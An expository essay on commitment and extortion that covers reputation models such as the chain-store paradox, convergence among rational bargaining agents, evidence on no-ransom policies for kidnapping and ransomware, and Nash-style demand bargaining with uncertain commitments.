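Suppose a target binds herself to refuse today, but nobody can verify this for twelve days. Her potential threateners will decide at times spread evenly over the next thirty days, so 40% of them will decide too early to see her policy. If all of those threaten her, s is 0.6 and t is 1, which is her break-even point. If only half of them do, she breaks even at a delay of about seventeen days. But a threatener who hears that she is about to bind herself, and doubts she has done so yet, has a reason to commit quickly, while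 she can still give in.

DiGiovanni describes one way for a party to protect itself during the delay. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. Bob might use the time to commit to a high demand, but only if he thinks this could influence her. She can therefore block herself from learning of his commitments, and let him see that she has done so. DiGiovanni warns that Bob may also block himself from learning of hers. Neither one's choice will then track the other's unless one of them has guessed correctly what the other will do.

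## Where beliefs about a target's decision procedure come from

A threatener who commits without seeing the target's policy has to guess what it is. In the base game, he leaves the target alone only if he thinks she is at least two-thirds likely to refuse. If he has reason to think so, refusal can protect her even though he commits first. The most obvious evidence is how she responded to earlier threats.

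### The chain-store paradox

Selten's chain-store game (1978) seems to show that a record of refusals is worthless. A chain has a branch in each of twenty towns. In one town after another, a local firm decides whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the chain cooperates with it or fights it. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) gives the payoffs.

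| What happens in a town | Local firm | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| The firm stays out | 1 | 5 |
| The firm enters and the chain cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| The firm enters and the chain fights | 0 | 0 |

If the chain cooperates in every town, it earns 40. If it fought the first three firms and this scared off the other seventeen, it would earn 85. But in the twentieth town there is nobody left to scare, so the chain will cooperate, and the last firm will enter whatever has happened before. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter the last firm, so the chain will cooperate there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every firm enters and the chain never fights.

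A target who faces twenty committed threateners in turn is in the same position. By backward induction, she gives in to all of them and loses 80. In *Lecture 9*, Wolitzky (2024) asks what the next entrant should do if the incumbent has fought the first hundred of a thousand entrants. The prediction that the incumbent would give in has then failed a hundred times, but by backward induction the next entrant should still enter.

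Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, traced the paradox to an assumption of common knowledge, under which every firm is certain that the chain would rather cooperate, certain that the others are certain of it, and so on. Nothing the chain does can then change anyone's prediction. Both that paper and Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) showed that a very small doubt is enough to change the result. The doubt is that the chain might enjoy fighting, in Kreps and Wilson's model, or might follow a rule of always fighting, in Milgrom and Roberts's. In both models, a chain that gives way even once reveals that it is ordinary, and later firms then enter. An ordinary chain therefore fights early entrants too, although it loses money on each fight.

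In one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, an entrant has as much to lose from a fight as to gain from cooperation. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist likes fighting keeps him out as long as more than ten rounds remain. Nobody tests the monopolist early on, because everyone can work out that it would fight. An ordinary monopolist starts to give way some of the time only near the end.

The base game is slightly less favourable to the target. Her payoff is 6 lower if she refuses than if she gives in, and deterring one later threat raises it by only 4, so each refusal is worthwhile only if it deters at least two. Kreps and Wilson noted that play near the end is more complicated with payoffs like these, but that entrants still stay out while enough rounds remain.

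Real firms may reason similarly. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that fierce price wars over coffee in the eastern United States may have helped persuade Procter & Gamble to keep its Folger's brand out of New York City.

### At most eleven threats

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved a general upper limit on how much a target would lose while building such a reputation. The result requires only that her opponents initially assign some probability, however small, to her being committed to the action she would most like to be known for.

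Suppose threateners initially think there is a 1% chance that the target is a committed refuser, someone who will refuse every threat whatever the consequences. Anyone who threatens her must think she is at most two-thirds likely to refuse. If she does refuse, observers apply Bayes' rule and divide their earlier probability that she is a committed refuser by the probability they had given to a refusal. Since that divisor is at most two thirds, the probability that she is a committed refuser rises by a factor of at least 1.5.

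After one refusal the probability is therefore at least 1.5%, after two at least 2.25%, and after eleven at least 86%. A twelfth threatener would have to think she is at least 86% likely to refuse, so he leaves her alone. In general, the number of threats can't exceed

log(prior) / log(2/3),

which is 11.4 for a prior of 1%.

She loses 110 over eleven refusals. If she gave in every time, she would lose 4 per encounter, or 112 after twenty-eight encounters. By then she has lost less by refusing, and the threats have stopped. The limit rises slowly as the prior falls.

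| Initial belief that she is a committed refuser | Most threats she can face | Most she can lose | Encounters needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 | 13 |
| 1% | 11 | 110 | 28 |
| 0.1% | 17 | 170 | 43 |
| One in a million | 34 | 340 | 85 |

It rises much faster as carrying out a threat becomes less harmful to the threatener. If carrying one out lowers his payoff by only 0.1, he will threaten her unless he is almost 98% sure that she will refuse. Each refusal may then raise the probability by as little as 2.5%. With a prior of 1%, she could face 186 threats, and it would take 465 encounters to make up the loss.

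As Wolitzky points out, a target can deter threateners who expect her to keep acting as if she were committed, even if they don't conclude that she is. This also works on a threatener who commits before he can see her current policy, provided he has seen what she did to others.

### When a record is not enough

The calculation assumes that each threatener meets the target only once, cares only about that encounter and sees all her past refusals. She also has to care enough about the future. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives a version of the limit that allows for impatience. Suppose she values each encounter at δ times the one before, and the eleven threats all come first. In an endless series, refusing is better than always giving in if

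10(1 − δ¹¹) < 4,

that is, if δ is above about 0.955.

The threateners must also interpret her record in roughly the same way. Suppose each one thinks that an uncommitted target would have refused everyone before him but will give in to him. He would then expect the same past refusals from either kind of target, so he still thinks there is only a 1% chance that she is committed, and he threatens her. The threats therefore never stop. Wolitzky notes that the theorem doesn't need a full equilibrium, but it does need threateners to respond to a common idea of what an uncommitted target would do.

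A single threatener who returns repeatedly is harder to deter than a series of different ones. In general, a repeat opponent may suspect that the other player would treat him worse if he changed his behaviour, so he won't change however consistent the other player is. Wolitzky describes an exception that fits the base game. A threatener who faces certain refusal can always get 0 by leaving the target alone, and she can't push him below that, so he has nothing to fear from stopping. This exception requires the target to be much more patient than the threatener. If he also has a reputation to protect, the two can end up in a war of attrition. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, each side usually dares the other to go one more round, even if both are almost certain to lose by it in the short run.

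In the eleven-threat calculation, the belief that the target is committed only rises, but outside information can lower it. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds such information about the incumbent's true type to the chain-store model, so an ordinary incumbent's reputation tends to decline between fights. If fighting costs more than a certain amount, some entry continues however long the game is, even when the incumbent is extremely patient. For a target, such information might be a leaked insurance policy that covers ransoms.

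The target may also not survive long enough to benefit from her reputation. Luo (2024), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, found that reputation can be useless even to a patient player whose every move is visible, if the players' actions can end the game permanently. If each carried-out threat has a 20% chance of ruining the target, she has less than a 9% chance of surviving eleven of them. Luo also found conditions under which reputation regains its full value, but one of them is that the player is likely enough to survive for gains in later rounds to make up for the early losses.

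A target who expects only one serious threat in her life has no later encounters in which to make up for what she loses by refusing. The threatener probably has no record of similar cases, though he may know how she behaved in smaller disputes. DiGiovanni doubts that he could learn much from such evidence. An agent's past choices depended on its beliefs about others at the time, and those beliefs have probably changed since. The earlier disputes may also have involved much lower stakes and more outside authority to keep order.

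### Whether rational agents decide alike

A threatener with no record of the target's past behavior might still work out what any rational target would do. If there is a best way to think about threats, sufficiently capable agents should all find it. He could then predict the target's response by asking what he would do in her place. A target who follows functional decision theory could treat her own decision as determining his prediction.

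*Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that an agent whose choices resemble other agents' choices has a reason not to threaten anyone, since those who resemble it would then make threats too. Suppose two such agents are equally likely to be threatener or target in the base game. If their shared policy is to make threats and give in to them, each expects ½ × 4 − ½ × 4 = 0, the same as if nobody made threats. If the policy is to make threats and refuse to give in, each expects −6. An updateless agent might keep to a policy of making no threats even after learning that it is in a position to profit from one. But this reasoning holds only if the agents' decisions are closely enough linked.

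DiGiovanni gives two reasons to doubt that agents will converge on the same methods for bargaining, though he accepts that extremely capable agents would probably converge on the most effective methods for many kinds of problem. First, agents may have to make high-stakes commitments long before they are that capable. Second, agents that share a decision theory don't necessarily share a decision procedure, the whole process by which an agent gets from its evidence to a choice. Two agents may use the same theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence about their counterparts, or take different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible.

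In the base game, two targets with the same decision theory can choose different policies. Suppose both follow functional decision theory and believe that a policy of giving in would certainly draw a threat, but one thinks that 30% of threateners commit blind and the other thinks that 50% do. Either would lose 4 by giving in. The first expects to lose 3 by refusing, so it refuses, while the second expects to lose 5, so it gives in. A threatener who knows their decision theory therefore can't predict whether a target will refuse unless he also knows what it believes about threateners like him.

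Some agents also have a reason to keep their decisions independent of their counterparts' decisions, hoping to win a concession. DiGiovanni thinks it is more realistic to imagine several clusters of rational agents, where agents can accurately predict each other from similarity alone only if they belong to the same cluster.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks convergence would prevent practically all conflict. Deterrence in a particular case requires less. Suppose a threatener knows that everyone in his own cluster refuses, and thinks half of the agents outside it do. If there is a chance c that the target belongs to his cluster, he expects refusal with probability

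c + ½(1 − c),

which is at least two thirds when c is at least one third. He leaves her alone even though he thinks she probably reasons differently from him. If carrying out the threat costs him only 0.1, however, c has to be above 95%. Partial convergence therefore deters expensive threats much better than cheap ones.

### Why equilibrium doesn't supply the missing belief

Game theorists often avoid asking where the threatener's belief comes from by assuming that the parties are in Nash equilibrium, which normally means that they have predicted each other correctly. This assumption excludes cases in which the threatener wrongly expects the target to give in.

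One traditional defence of the assumption is that a player can deduce his opponent's choice by imagining himself in her position. In a 1984 passage that DiGiovanni quotes, the economist David Pearce objected that this takes for granted that she has only one rational choice. If she has several, he may reasonably expect the wrong one.

That year Pearce and another economist, Douglas Bernheim, independently proposed a weaker standard called rationalizability, which doesn't require either player's beliefs to be correct. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the other player will do. That belief can include only strategies that are themselves best responses to a belief of the same kind, and so on without end.

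In the base game, a threat can meet a refusal if each party commits without seeing the other's choice. The threatener may threaten because he expects the target to give in, since he thinks she expects a threat. The target may refuse because she is sure he won't threaten, since she thinks he expects a refusal. Each can consistently regard the other as rational, and they end up with payoffs of −2 and −10. But if the target thinks there is even a slight chance of a threat, she can justify refusing only by believing that her policy affects what some threateners do.

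In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that, under certain conditions, the parties can instead learn to predict each other. The same players must meet repeatedly, see what happens each time and choose the best response to their beliefs. Their initial beliefs must not rule out anything that actually has a positive chance of happening. In time, they come to predict the actual course of play accurately and behave almost as they would in an equilibrium of the repeated game.

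A threatener who meets a target only once cannot learn how she decides from repeated encounters. Even over many encounters, he learns only from what happens. If he leaves her alone because he expects her to refuse, he never finds out whether she would have. DiGiovanni adds that an agent's beliefs about a particular bargaining problem may depend on much more than the available data, so two agents with plenty of evidence and reasonable priors can still disagree about what a third will do. DiGiovanni also does not think it helps much to model the parties as uncertain only about each other's private information, such as how much each values the prize. They would still have to predict which strategy the other had chosen, and a strategy is not a fixed fact like the value someone places on a prize.

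The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thought that dealing with other agents requires no special kind of rationality. In a 1996 passage that DiGiovanni quotes, Stalnaker called their acts "just facts about an uncertain world", like chance events and natural disasters. On his view, what other agents want matters only because it helps predict what they will do.

Rosenthal had proposed something similar for games in which players move in turn and can see every earlier move. In his example, you can take a guaranteed sum of money or let an anonymous stranger choose between two outcomes: either you get a million dollars and the stranger gets one dollar, or neither of you gets anything. The stranger would gain a dollar by choosing the first, yet most people Rosenthal asked would have settled for less than a million to avoid the risk. He concluded that a player should assign probabilities to other people's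 moves just as he would to chance events.

He then applied this to the chain store. If the last firm isn't quite certain that the chain will cooperate, it has a little less to gain by entering. That gives the chain a slight reason to fight the second-to-last firm, which makes entry even less attractive to that firm. If firms think the chain is more likely to choose an action the more it gains from it, these small doubts can build up from town to town until most firms stay out.

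On this view, a threatener estimates the chance of refusal from whatever he knows about targets, much as an insurer estimates the chance of a flood. He then compares his estimate with the two-thirds threshold to decide what to do, but the theory of rational choice doesn't determine what the estimate should be.

### Whether selection favours refusers

Competition might lead everyone to refuse threats even if reasoning alone doesn't. Agents who lose less to threats should keep more of their resources, and others may copy them.

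DiGiovanni thinks selection favors a policy only where others can observe it. He adds that a causal decision theorist can make any beneficial commitment without adopting a logical decision theory. He also cites work by Bell and colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Their 2021 paper showed that, under some assumptions, one common type of learner can settle only on policies that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

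More generally, he objects that how well a way of bargaining works depends on the counterparts an agent meets, and those may depend on which agents happened to be around at the start.

If threateners know only what share of targets refuse, refusers lose more than other targets while that share is below two thirds, and nobody loses anything once it is above two thirds. *Factors of extortion scenarios* therefore treats measures against extortion as a public good, which people are tempted to let others provide.

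Now suppose a threatener has a 30% chance of recognising a particular target's policy, and otherwise relies on the share of refusers. The table shows each kind of target's average loss per encounter.

| Share of refusers in the population | A refuser loses | A target who gives in loses |
|---|---|---|
| Below two thirds | 7 | 4 |
| Above two thirds | 0 | 1.2 |

If targets who lose less become more common, refusers will disappear from a population where they start at 60%, but will take over almost completely where they start at 70%. A threatener from the first population has learned that committing before seeing a target's policy works, and a target from the second has learned that threateners leave refusers alone. If the two meet as strangers, each will follow the policy that worked best against everyone they had met before. He will commit, she will refuse, and he will get −2 and she will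 get −10.

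## What kidnapping, ransomware and experiments show

For decades some governments have declared that they will never pay kidnappers, and Italy went further by freezing the money of victims' families. Researchers have struggled to tell whether such policies reduce kidnapping, partly because nobody records the kidnappings that a policy prevented.

### What a pledge not to pay requires

*To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) examines when a government would want to commit to never negotiating with hostage-takers. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) summarises the model. The government first decides how much to spend on protection. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain, given their chances of seizing a hostage and of winning a concession. A pledge never to negotiate is certain to deter them only if four conditions hold. The terrorists must believe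 the pledge, they must gain nothing from hostage-taking except through concessions, protection must be good enough to make abductions fail, and both sides must have all the relevant information. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice.

The condition about information matters because a government doesn't know how much harm refusing will do until it learns who the hostages are. Israel had a policy of not negotiating, but it was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974.

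A kidnapper can exploit this. Suppose that a government always loses 4 by conceding, while refusing loses it 2 for nine out of ten potential hostages and 10 for the tenth. Once it knows who the hostage is, it will refuse in nine cases out of ten. A kidnapper who seizes people at random then has a 10% chance of a concession, well below the one-third threshold in the base game, but one who can pick out the tenth person is sure to get a concession. Knowing more about the government makes the kidnapper harder to deter here, because he knows which hostage it will concede for. Sandler and Arce conclude that a government would have to remove its own discretion, for example through a constitutional amendment or a heavy punishment for conceding.

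### Fifty years of American refusal

In March 1973 the terrorist group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. Among other things, it demanded the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked about this, President Nixon said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the news and murdered both diplomats and a Belgian official within hours. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, recounts how Nixon's answer about one case became general policy. Nixon's refusal came too late to deter the men in Khartoum, so it could deter only later kidnappers who knew about it.

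Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking at the RAND Corporation in the early 1970s, found little sign of such a benefit. A University of Maryland database lists 356 kidnappings of US nationals from 1970 to 2016, including 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s. With about eight cases a year, the effect of a policy is hard to separate from chance and from the rise and fall of particular groups. Americans top the list of nationalities, followed by the British (149 cases), whose government also refuses to pay ransoms. The French and Germans, whose governments are thought to pay, have 143 and 108. But these totals also depend on how many people from each country live and travel in dangerous places.

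Jenkins writes that the policy might not deter a kidnapper who doesn't know about it, doesn't believe it or doesn't care. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, some of them mentally impaired, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings and probably didn't understand American policy. Other kidnappers had reason to doubt it, because the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages in Lebanon released, and the United States has generally let families, companies and other governments pay to free Americans.

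Jenkins considers indifference the most important of the three. Unknown perpetrators, apparently mostly criminal gangs, carried out 118 of the kidnappings, and a gang will take a family's money as readily as a government's. Terrorists may also want publicity, a shield against bombing or leverage over another government. In the base game, the threatener's payoff after a refusal is −2, but for a group that wants publicity it may well be positive.

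There is better evidence that concessions encourage further kidnappings. In September 1969 Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. Guerrillas then seized the Japanese consul general and the German and Swiss ambassadors, and Brazil freed 40 prisoners for the German and 70 for the Swiss. The guerrillas could form their expectations from what Brazil had done, without an announced policy. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, which refused to make concessions. Jenkins thinks the kidnappings ended in both countries mainly because the groups responsible were destroyed.

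In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) estimated how concessions affect the number of kidnappings. They divided countries into three groups by how often kidnappers won concessions, and used a statistical model that detects shifts in the rate of kidnapping. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiations led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and between 26% and 57% more in 1978–2013.

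| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The difference between refusers and payers is smaller than their reputations suggest. By the base game's reasoning, a kidnapper who relied on the later figures would find it worth seizing an American if he would lose less from a refusal than 12% of what he would gain from a concession. For someone from one of the ten paying countries, the limit would be 31%. Only kidnappers between those limits have a reason to avoid Americans in particular, because those with less to lose would seize either hostage and those with more to lose would seize neither.

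Two other studies that Jenkins describes found no such avoidance. In 2015 Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, of the military academy at West Point, concluded that nationality affected what jihadist groups did with their hostages but apparently not whom they took. They thought many kidnappers seized whoever was within reach. In 2017 researchers at New America, a think tank, examined 1,185 kidnappings of Westerners since 2001 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. Jenkins adds that many abductions took place in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans, which might partly explain what Brandt and colleagues found.

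The findings may be compatible, because Loertscher and Milton allow that ransoms may encourage groups to kidnap more people in general without leading them to single out citizens of countries that pay. If so, kidnappers' beliefs about Western hostages as a whole would matter a good deal, but one country's refusal to pay would do little to protect its own citizens.

Those citizens also fare worse once taken hostage. According to the New America study, jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but one in three from Britain and one in four from the United States. Loertscher and Milton found that such groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones.

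A rough calculation combines these figures with the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues, which implies that 187 people would be kidnapped under a policy of concessions for every 100 under a policy of refusal. About 22 people die if kidnappers kill 12% of the 187, and 47 die if they kill 47% of the 100. Even if refusal prevents almost half of all kidnappings, it saves hostages' lives only if kidnappers kill less than about 22% of the people they take under that policy. The calculation leaves out the people whom terrorists might kill using ransom money, and that risk is now one of the main arguments for the American policy. It also attributes the whole difference between 47% and 12% to refusal, which is almost certainly wrong. Jenkins points to the jihadists' particular hatred of the United States, and a policy of refusal also changes which kidnappers take Americans.

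### The threats that remain

Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) analysed this second problem in a dispute about international crises. Two pairs of political scientists had studied cases in which one state threatened a second and a third state then threatened to defend the second. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett found that the defender's threat succeeded in 34 of 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 of those 58 cases as genuine and found at most two successes. They excluded many of the others because there was too little evidence that one side or the other seriously meant to fight.

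Fearon argues that deterrence should work worse in the remaining cases, even though the threats in them were more credible. A state that expects firm resistance will start a crisis only if it wants something badly enough to risk a war, so another credible threat is unlikely to stop it. If it expects an easy gain instead, it may back down at the first sign of resistance.

Suppose a hundred states have a quarrel with the same defender. Ten would rather fight than drop it, and the other ninety will drop it if they see a real risk of war. The defender answers every challenge with a threat.

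| What challengers expect of the defender | States that start a crisis | States that then back down | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will resist | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| It will yield | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The defender with the firm reputation seems to fail every time, although its reputation has prevented ninety crises. Fearon calls preventing a first challenge "general deterrence" and trying to stop a challenge already under way "immediate deterrence". Only general deterrence is possible in the base game, because the threatener can't back down once he has committed.

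Fearon finds this pattern in the crisis of July 1914. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, apparently thought Russia about as likely as not to fight over Austria's demands on Serbia, and Britain less likely. When Russia began to mobilise, the German leaders soon concluded that it would fight, but they had already accepted that risk. A British warning on 29 July left them unsure whether Britain would fight, but it led Bethmann to urge restraint on Vienna, too late to have any effect. In 1903, Germany was using gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela and had not expected American resistance. It agreed to arbitration after Theodore Roosevelt assembled a fleet in the Caribbean, though it was far from clear that he would go to war. Fearon chose these cases to illustrate the argument, so they are a weak test of it.

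Anyone who knows that the United States won't pay and kidnaps an American anyway probably wants something other than money. Americans would then die in captivity more often than other hostages even if the policy never changed how any kidnapper treated his victim. Jenkins's three reasons call for the same caution, because the kidnappers who took Americans will mostly be people who didn't know about the policy, didn't believe it or didn't care, whether it deterred many others or none. To find out whether it deterred anyone, one needs to know how many kidnappings there would have been without it, which Brandt and colleagues tried to estimate.

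### Italy freezes the families' money

In March 1991 Italy made it compulsory to freeze the assets of kidnap victims and their close relatives. Magistrates could previously decide this case by case. A kidnapper who knows about such a law doesn't need to judge how stubborn a family is, because the law is meant to stop even a desperate family from paying. If making refusal visible and hard to reverse were enough to deter kidnappers, kidnapping should have dropped sharply after 1991.

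Most of the drop came before the law. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the 'Ndrangheta*, counted 688 kidnappings for ransom in Italy between 1968 and 2012. There were about 46 a year from 1974 to 1984 and ten a year in the following decade, after which they almost ceased. Barbieri and Mete therefore call the law a weak explanation. They give more weight to political pressure and to police action, including an operation at Luino in which the security forces killed an entire gang before a planned abduction. They also think it highly likely that people kept paying ransoms after 1991 and that the state had secretly paid intermediaries. Kidnappers who knew this had good reason to doubt that the money had been cut off.

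Paying doesn't always end a threat, although it does in the base game. In 1988 the family of Cesare Casella paid a billion lire for his release. The kidnappers told them to consider it a first instalment, and held him until he escaped after two years in captivity.

Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, examined 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in which the victim survived. Only 13% took place after the new law. The law had no clear effect on the length of captivity until they adjusted for a long-term trend towards longer kidnappings. After that adjustment, a victim was about three times as likely to regain freedom on any given day once the law was in force. But while some of the later kidnappings ended within days, others lasted around 200 days. This is probably because kidnappers could avoid the freeze by settling before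 the authorities acted, while families who missed that chance needed time to raise money secretly through friends.

Detotto and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show how the law affected the decision to kidnap. A later encyclopedia entry, *Ransom Kidnapping* (Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, 2019), nevertheless states that limiting a family's ability to pay makes the crime less frequent, though it may also affect how long victims are held and how many die. The law may have helped end ransom kidnapping in Italy, but kidnappings were already declining before it, so it can't have been the main cause.

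### Ransomware and the British ban

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban schools, councils and hospitals from paying ransomware demands. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) presents this as the first ban of its kind. The ban will also cover operators of critical national infrastructure (Zorz, 2026, *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*). It is not yet in force, and the government plans to enact it through a forthcoming National Security Bill (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*).

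Other victims may still pay. An earlier proposal would have required them to get a licence first, but under the new plan they will only have to disclose a payment afterwards. Medium and large organisations will have to report attacks within 72 hours. Martin adds that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament the government still lacked a comprehensive picture of ransomware incidents. That will make it hard to compare the number of attacks before and after the ban.

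How much the ban deters attacks depends on whether attackers choose their victims. In an untargeted attack, a gang breaks into any system with a certain weakness and may never learn the victim's policy. Suppose it attacks 1,000 organisations, of which 30% would pay £100,000 each, and the ban covers 100 of them. If the covered organisations are otherwise typical and all obey, the number that pay falls from 300 to 270, and the gang's income falls from £30 million to £27 million. The attack is still profitable unless it costs £27 million or more. The covered organisations are as likely to be attacked as before, and they can no longer pay to end it.

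A ransomware gang loses little when a victim refuses, since it has usually encrypted the files already. So it will keep making threats until it expects nearly every victim to refuse.

A gang that selects its victims can avoid the 100 organisations covered by the ban if it knows about the ban and believes it, and may then concentrate on the other 900. Jenkins describes a similar shift in Argentina in the 1970s, when the government refused to bargain with guerrillas but companies paid. The guerrillas turned from officials to business executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A ban can therefore protect the organisations it covers while increasing the danger to others. It will do less against attackers who want to sell stolen data or cause disruption.

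A law against paying ransoms should be more convincing than the national policy the British Library cited after Rhysida's attack, because managers who wanted to pay would have to break it. But it may still face the problem that Lapan and Sandler identified. If an attack stops a large hospital from treating patients, ministers will see how much harm refusing to pay would do in that case, and attackers may guess in advance which hospitals would put ministers under the most pressure.

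### What carries over from the laboratory

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who plays. The researcher also controls how well players can see each other's choices. In Huck and Müller's test of Bagwell's theorem with students, the advantage of committing first survived slight noise in what the second player saw.

The first round is the most relevant to a single encounter between strangers, because leaders had not yet learned that followers mostly trusted the signal. Leaders were less willing to commit in that round than in later ones.

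The students also knew each other's payoffs and the error rate, and the follower received a signal before choosing. A kidnapper who seizes whoever is within reach has no signal about his victim, only a general idea of who pays, which he may have formed from ransoms that other families paid in other countries.

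## Bargaining when neither side knows the other's demand

When two parties each commit to a demand before learning the other's, both are in the position of a threatener who commits before seeing the target's policy. Suppose they have 100 units to share and each demands some amount. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing.

A wary bargainer thinks her counterpart will demand 40 with probability 0.70, 50 with probability 0.20 and 60 with probability 0.10. A confident bargainer assigns the same demands probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The table shows what each bargainer can expect from her own demand.

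| She asks for | Wary bargainer expects | Confident bargainer expects |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 45 | 47.5 |
| 60 | 42 | 51 |

If she demands 60 instead of 50, she gains 10 if he demands 40 and loses 50 if he demands 50. If he demands 60, she gets nothing either way. So 60 is the better demand only if she thinks he is more than five times as likely to demand 40 as 50.

Two confident bargainers both ask for 60 and get nothing, though each chose well ex ante. A confident bargainer also gets nothing against a wary one, because their demands of 60 and 50 exceed the 100 available. In the earlier game of Chicken, a crash required two unusually optimistic drivers, but here one confident bargainer is enough to prevent a deal, because the wary one still insists on half.

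### Nash's threats and the choice of an equilibrium

Economists call this a Nash demand game. Nash used it in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) to extend his theory of bargaining to situations with threats. Each party first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if they fail to agree. They tell each other their threats, and then each makes a demand without seeing the other's.

Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, provided both parties prefer it to failure, because a party that asked for less would get less and one that asked for more would cause a failure. Nash chose among these equilibria by making the parties slightly unsure which demands are compatible. If each extra unit either party demands raises the chance of failure by two percentage points, then at a split of 70 to 30, the party with 70 would gain 1 by asking for another unit but lose about 1.4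 through the added risk, so it does better to ask for less. The party with 30 would gain 1 and lose only 0.6, so it asks for more. At 50 each, the gain and the loss are equal, so neither party has a reason to change its demand.

A threat changes the bargaining outcome by changing what each party gets if they fail to agree. With payoffs like these, the parties split the gain from agreeing equally. In the base game, each party is 6 better off if the target pays than if the threat is carried out, so the threatener's demand is the one Nash's theory predicts once the threat is in force.

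But Nash's argument selects an equilibrium, in which each party correctly expects the other's demand. It gives a confident bargainer no reason to ask for less than 60 unless she already expects her counterpart to follow the argument. In the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, Crawford (2013) describes bargaining as at heart a coordination problem in which beliefs largely determine the outcome.

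The slides also describe experiments by Alvin Roth and his collaborators, who had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a player a 1% chance of winning a prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. The players could exchange messages and offers until a deadline, and got nothing if they hadn't agreed by then. When each player knew only their own prize, almost all pairs agreed on 50 tickets each. When both knew both prizes, they could also consider giving the $5 player 80 tickets, so that each would win $4 on average. Agreements then averaged about halfway between these two splits and varied much more.

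Between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, depending on the conditions. They failed most often when both players knew enough to apply more than one standard, or when they weren't sure what the other knew. A demand for 80 tickets and a demand for 50 are incompatible, even though both can come from a sincere idea of equal treatment. These players could talk, so parties who must commit without talking would probably do worse.

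### Commitments that may fail

Vincent Crawford modelled Schelling's account of bargaining in 1982. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, restates the model with slightly different payoffs. Two parties announce demands. If the demands clash, each party privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, which is either nothing or more than the whole prize. Each then decides whether to stick to its demand. If q is the chance of the large loss, there is always an equilibrium in which the parties disagree with probability q². If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

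Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a starker result in 2008. In their model, each party can try to bind itself to a demand at a small cost, and the attempt succeeds with a fixed probability. Suppose this probability is one half. If both parties remain free, they split the 100 units evenly. If only one is bound, the other accepts whatever that party's demand leaves. The table gives one party's expected payoff, ignoring the cost.

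| | Other party stays free | Other party tries to bind itself to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays free | 50 | 25 |
| Tries to bind itself to 100 | 75 | 37.5 |

Each party does better by trying to commit to demanding everything, whatever the other does, so both try. A quarter of the time, both succeed and get nothing. This happens even though each correctly expects the other to demand everything, because a party facing that demand has nothing to lose by making it too.

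If attempts to commit never fail, a party that expects the other to claim everything does better not to try, because this saves the cost of an attempt. The game then resembles Chicken. Either one party takes everything, or both choose at random whether to commit. In the random case, with a cost of 1 unit, each commits 98% of the time, so they clash in about 96% of encounters.

In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) objects that the chance of success in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model doesn't depend on what the parties demand. In practice, a side finds it harder to back down when the other's demand would leave it very little. In Dutta's model, a party therefore loses more by conceding the further it has to retreat.

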